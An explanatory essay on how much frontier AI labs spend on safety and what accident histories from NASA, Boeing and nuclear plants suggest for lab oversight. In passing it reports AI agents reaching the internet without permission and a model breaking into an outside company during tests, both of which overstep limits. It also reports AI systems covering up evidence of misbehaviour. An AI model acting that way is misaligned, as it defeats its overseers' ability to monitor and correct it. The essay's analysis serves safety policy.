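Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. At the end of June it held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments. How much it spends on safety is much harder to establish.

Company accounts do not list spending on safety separately. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that computing power for research and development made up 42 per cent of Anthropic's spending in 2025, compared with 45 per cent at MiniMax and 59 per cent at Z.ai, two Chinese developers, for parts of the same year. Its other categories are staff, computing power for serving customers, and everything else, so the breakdown does not show how much went to safety.

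Anthropic's draft prospectus has since provided firmer totals for 2025. Operating expenses were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in the draft, but said that this research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled people, and that the returns on it are unclear.

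The most useful figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September. From 13 to 20 July, about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI research and development went to safety work. Anthropic discovered the incidents just after that week, so the figure does not reflect its response to them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic considers the estimate conservative, and that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. One week may also be unrepresentative.

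News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 per cent, measures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as the share of computing power in AI-led research that went to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing power used by AI-led work. The 6 per cent figure is safer to use.

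Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If about 60 per cent of that went to research and development, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply, and 6 per cent of the research and development spending went to safety, safety spending would be around $320 million for the six months, excluding salaries. The true amount could be very different, because both percentages may have changed during the year.

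OpenAI's abandoned pledge was for 20 per cent of the computing capacity it had secured by 2023, while Anthropic's 6 per cent is a share of its current research computing, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Neither shows how much would be enough.

Staff numbers are also unclear. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on the safety of its current products. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but did not give their sizes. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, but that total does not show how many work on safety.

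Some researchers use the share of a lab's papers with titles about safety as a substitute for spending figures. Labs keep secret most of the research that makes their models more capable, so this share overstates how much of their work is on safety. The result also depends on which publications the researchers count. Anthropic puts many of its safety papers on a separate website, and Google DeepMind publishes a great deal of science that has little to do with its main AI models. Counting papers also ignores how long each one took to produce.

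No frontier lab discloses how much it spends on safety each year, or how much of that pays for monitoring its own tests, so outsiders can't tell whether a lab's safety work is keeping up with its growth. Anthropic's computing costs almost quadrupled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so its safety spending could have doubled and still have fallen by almost half relative to those costs.

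## How far the accident evidence applies to AI labs

Because AI labs publish so little about what they spend on safety, much of the argument about them relies on comparisons with NASA, Boeing and nuclear plants. These comparisons are more useful for understanding how organisations make decisions under pressure than for understanding the hazard itself. Engineers could inspect an O-ring or a weld, but nobody can yet inspect an AI model and reliably tell how it will behave.

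### The case that old failures will recur

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger* launch, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes, and argue that all four also operate in frontier AI labs.

| Mechanism | Older example | Counterpart in AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe to launch | Competition between labs, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like delays |
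| False assurance from past success | Each flight that survived O-ring damage made the next approval easier | Each model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes it harder to argue for stricter standards |
| Structural secrecy | Three Mile Island's operators handled faults informally, so nobody analysed them | Safety researchers' findings may not reach the people who decide on releases |
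| Weaker independent oversight | Boeing staff did much of the FAA's checking | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies |

The incidents of 2026 support applying parts of the accident evidence to AI labs. OpenAI's executives responded to a warning about unmonitored tests by insisting on speed, and its incident leaders did not understand what other staff had seen in May. Anthropic kept running hacking tests for six months after its first break-in without noticing anything wrong, which is how false assurance builds up.

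Barkett and colleagues also argue that labs are in a worse position because they combine all four mechanisms, while each older case involved only one. This underrates the older cases, since Boeing's, for example, combined pressure to save time and money, a project leader who did not know how MCAS worked, and a regulator that relied on the company's own staff.

Kroll and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of failures, including the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that rising interest rates would badly damage its bond holdings. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later losses on those bonds set off a run. The researchers warn that AI safety tests will likewise achieve little if managers release products that fail them. They argue that AI is not too new for ordinary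 safety engineering, because complex software has always behaved in ways its designers did not expect.

### What the comparison cannot prove

Barkett and colleagues chose disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly. They acknowledge that these cases show "how the dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure". They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. The review is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covered research that applied the concept of normalisation of deviance, and researchers probably looked for it where they expected to find it.

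They also concede that they have no proof of normalisation of deviance at the labs, because safety researchers might resign and a company might rewrite its safety policy even if it were learning from experience. They suggest comparing successive versions of each lab's policies. If a lab is learning, changes should follow new safety findings, whereas if it is drifting, the rules should loosen after competitors act.

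Some AI companies have recently made their promises to pause depend on what competitors do, which looks like drift in safety standards. OpenAI has also recently introduced a rule that staff should pause work when they cannot quickly rule out a serious alert. That looks like learning, though it took a public accident for the company to adopt the rule.

AI labs also know far more about this kind of failure than NASA or Boeing did. They employ safety researchers, and some publish warnings about their own technology. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness helps little if the organisation's structure stays the same. NASA's history supports them, since the agency was already studying the Navy's submarine programme when it lost *Columbia*.

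### The case against copying other industries

Aircraft carrier crews and air traffic controllers repeat much the same operations every day, and their mistakes soon become obvious, so they can learn which precautions work and write them into a checklist. AI research changes constantly, and a checklist borrowed from aviation might contain many items that make no sense in a lab. Staff would learn to tick those items anyway, so the checklist could create the normalisation of deviance it was meant to prevent.

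Kroll and colleagues share some of this worry, although they want labs to learn from older industries. They warn against treating culture as an operating system that a company can install, and say that safety documents can become "expensive but meaningless rituals" if nobody uses them to make decisions.

The objection applies more to inventing new training methods than to running tests. Tests of a model's hacking ability are repetitive, and labs run them in large numbers. A lab does not need to understand how a model reasons to check whether the machine it runs on can reach the internet.

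### Growing budgets and scarce chips

Labs' budgets are growing fast, whereas the shuttle's was shrinking before the *Columbia* accident. A lab's total budget therefore matters less to safety than the shuttle's did, and the experience and habits of its staff matter more. None of the frontier labs is much more than a decade old, as Barkett and colleagues point out, while Boeing had been building 737s for five decades. A rich company can buy chips much faster than it can develop staff who have dealt with its past failures.

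Safety work also competes with products for resources more directly than it did in most of the older organisations. A refinery could not use its inspectors to refine oil, but an AI lab can use the chips that run a safety monitor to train a new model or serve paying customers instead. A larger budget does not end this competition, because managers face the same choice over each new chip. Money matters more at AI labs, but its effect on safety depends on how much they allocate to safety work, not on the size of the total budget.

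### A hazard that is hard to measure

*Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft test engineer who now works on AI standards, compares AI models to the shuttle's O-rings, because developers do not fully understand why the models sometimes behave unexpectedly. It argues that labs and governments should invest much more in designs that engineers can prove safe, even if this delays products. But nobody knows whether such designs are possible for the most capable models, so a lab cannot get a cost estimate for one the way BP could for a flare at Texas City.

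This makes safety culture matter more, because a lab that does not know which precautions to buy depends on staff who investigate odd results. The difference is less relevant to the incidents of 2026, when the missing precautions were ordinary ones such as reading logs.

Labs also have no agreed accident rate, or agreed definitions for calculating one. According to the same essay, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it at 1 in 100, a difference of a factor of 1,000. But both groups agreed on what counted as a flight and a loss, so their estimates could be compared with the final record of two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 67.5.

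AI researchers have not settled on equivalent units. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Nobody can tell whether 44 is a lot without knowing how many times agents ran normally. A lab therefore cannot calculate how much safety spending is enough, so its managers' assumptions have more influence on the decision.

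AI products also change much faster than submarines or reactors. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an accurate finding about a lab can become misleading within days or weeks, because the lab may have changed its models or the software around them. Labs therefore have to repeat their checks constantly, which takes staff and computing power, so money matters more here than it did for the older technologies. Culture cannot change nearly as fast, as the slow recovery at Davis-Besse showed.

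### Weak regulators and outspoken staff

If Rose is right that the FAA's close attention protects the largest airlines' passengers when profits fall, a lab without such a regulator is more exposed to financial pressure and bad habits. Tom's Hardware reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to "self-police" AI development after talks at the White House. Kroll and colleagues think self-regulation can work where a company has long-term reasons to be careful, such as avoiding lost data. They argue that outside pressure is needed where safety conflicts with the company's interests.

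Some of that pressure comes from employees. Leading AI developers can choose where they work, and Kroll and colleagues observe that they move when they think a company is not serious about safety. This makes culture matter more, because a lab that neglects safety may lose people it cannot easily replace. But when a critic resigns, the company loses someone who might have objected to the next bad decision. OpenAI's former staff have told the public a great deal about the company, but they are no longer there to argue with its executives.

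### A protected share of computing power

A protected safety budget would stop managers from taking chips from safety teams whenever a product needed them. Unlike OpenAI's pledge in 2023, it should be a share of the company's current computing power. Outsiders should also be able to check it, or managers could meet the target by relabelling product work as safety.

Even a well-funded programme can miss the hazard, as Anthropic's security programme did in spring 2026. Someone in the company has to look for neglected hazards and be able to move money to address them.

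### Stop authority and a separate reporting line

Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to report to people who are not responsible for release dates, and to be able to delay or halt a release without being overruled by the managers who want to ship it. The company would also have to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up by a separate route. Under such a system, OpenAI's executives would have had to explain to someone not responsible for the product schedule why unmonitored tests should continue. The system might have made less difference at Anthropic, which has reported no such objection.

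An official critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues treated the dissent as a formality. It also helps if the company decides in advance which concerns will stop work, so that staff do not have to win the argument each time.

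Large internet companies already do something similar to keep their services running, called site reliability engineering. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will accept. For example, a service that must work 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that time, the company can hold back new features until it is reliable again. Senior managers can usually override the limit, but they are expected to explain why in a written review.

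An error budget makes no sense for catastrophes, because nobody would agree to an acceptable number of them. A lab could still set one for lesser events, such as agents reaching the internet without permission, and halt testing when they became too frequent. Kroll and colleagues caution that error budgets work because leaders value a reputation for reliability. A lab has less reason to respect a limit on harm that falls mainly on other people.

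Stop authority costs more in delays than in salaries, but as Leveson's simulations of NASA suggested, it still requires enough qualified staff.

### Protected reports of near misses

Aviation has a system for reporting safety problems anonymously and without blame, and Barkett and colleagues want an equivalent for AI. The OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in late May could have used such a system to warn people outside its management. Other labs might then have checked their tests two months earlier. But many Boeing employees distrusted their company's confidential system, so an independent body would probably receive franker reports than a lab's own managers.

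People can report only what they notice, and nobody noticed Anthropic's first break-in for months. Labs have an advantage over airlines because software can search the record of everything an agent did, but this depends on the record being accurate. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and urged labs to protect their monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. Good reporting therefore requires money for automated searches as well as a culture where staff are willing to speak up.

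### Outside audits

Brundage and colleagues propose audits of whole companies, covering their models, computing hardware and management, including safety culture. They argue that an auditor can be right about one product and still misjudge the company. For example, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. When METR published the results in March 2026, Anthropic still did not know that one of its models had broken into an outside company in January, during a partner's test.

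The proposal describes four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | One AI system and some internal information | Possible already |
| 2: moderate | At least several months | Several systems, past incidents, records of computing power, and staff interviews | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
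| 3: high | Several years | All models and any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything needed to detect deliberate deception | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The second level would be much more useful for separating the effects of money from those of culture, because auditors could find out how much computing power went to safety, then ask staff whether managers had let them use it.

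If labs pay their own auditors, they may choose lenient ones. The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and would create a body to oversee them, as the United States has for accountants who audit companies. It also warns that audits could become a formality. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the idea. Audits also cannot stop dangerous work by themselves. For example, Congress's auditors had been warning about the Navy's overstretched crews for two years before the collisions.

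### Independent investigation of accidents

After the Hugging Face breach, METR proposed that labs log such incidents and let independent researchers lead or closely review inquiries into the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research much less. Their review was limited to one week, and they could not run the prototype because the company had deactivated it.

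The investigators' main obstacle was a lack of legal power rather than money. OpenAI paid for the computing power used in the inquiry, which was worth about $400,000 at its public prices. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the breach. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend the NTSB as a model, because it is independent of the airlines and the FAA and publishes its findings in full.

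Such a body would make it harder for a lab to limit an inquiry to technical causes, as BP did after Texas City. It could also examine budgets and executives' emails, which the outside review of OpenAI did not cover. Its main weakness is that it would act after an accident. Barkett and colleagues fear that a large enough AI accident might be impossible to recover from or explain, so investigators would need to study near misses as well.

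### Hiring from nuclear power and aviation

David Robinson argues for learning from these industries because "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" so that one human error cannot cause a disaster, as quoted in Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

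People with this background could help labs immediately with familiar tasks, such as checking a contractor's work or deciding who may restart a test after an alarm. They would know less about which behaviour is unusual in an AI model, so they would have to work closely with the researchers who built it. Their planning would take time, as Robinson says, so a lab would have to accept slower releases.

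Experience in these industries does not guarantee safety. Boeing and Davis-Besse both employed many specialists, but their managers put the schedule first. A lab that hired such people without giving them the authority to stop work could easily put its schedule first too.
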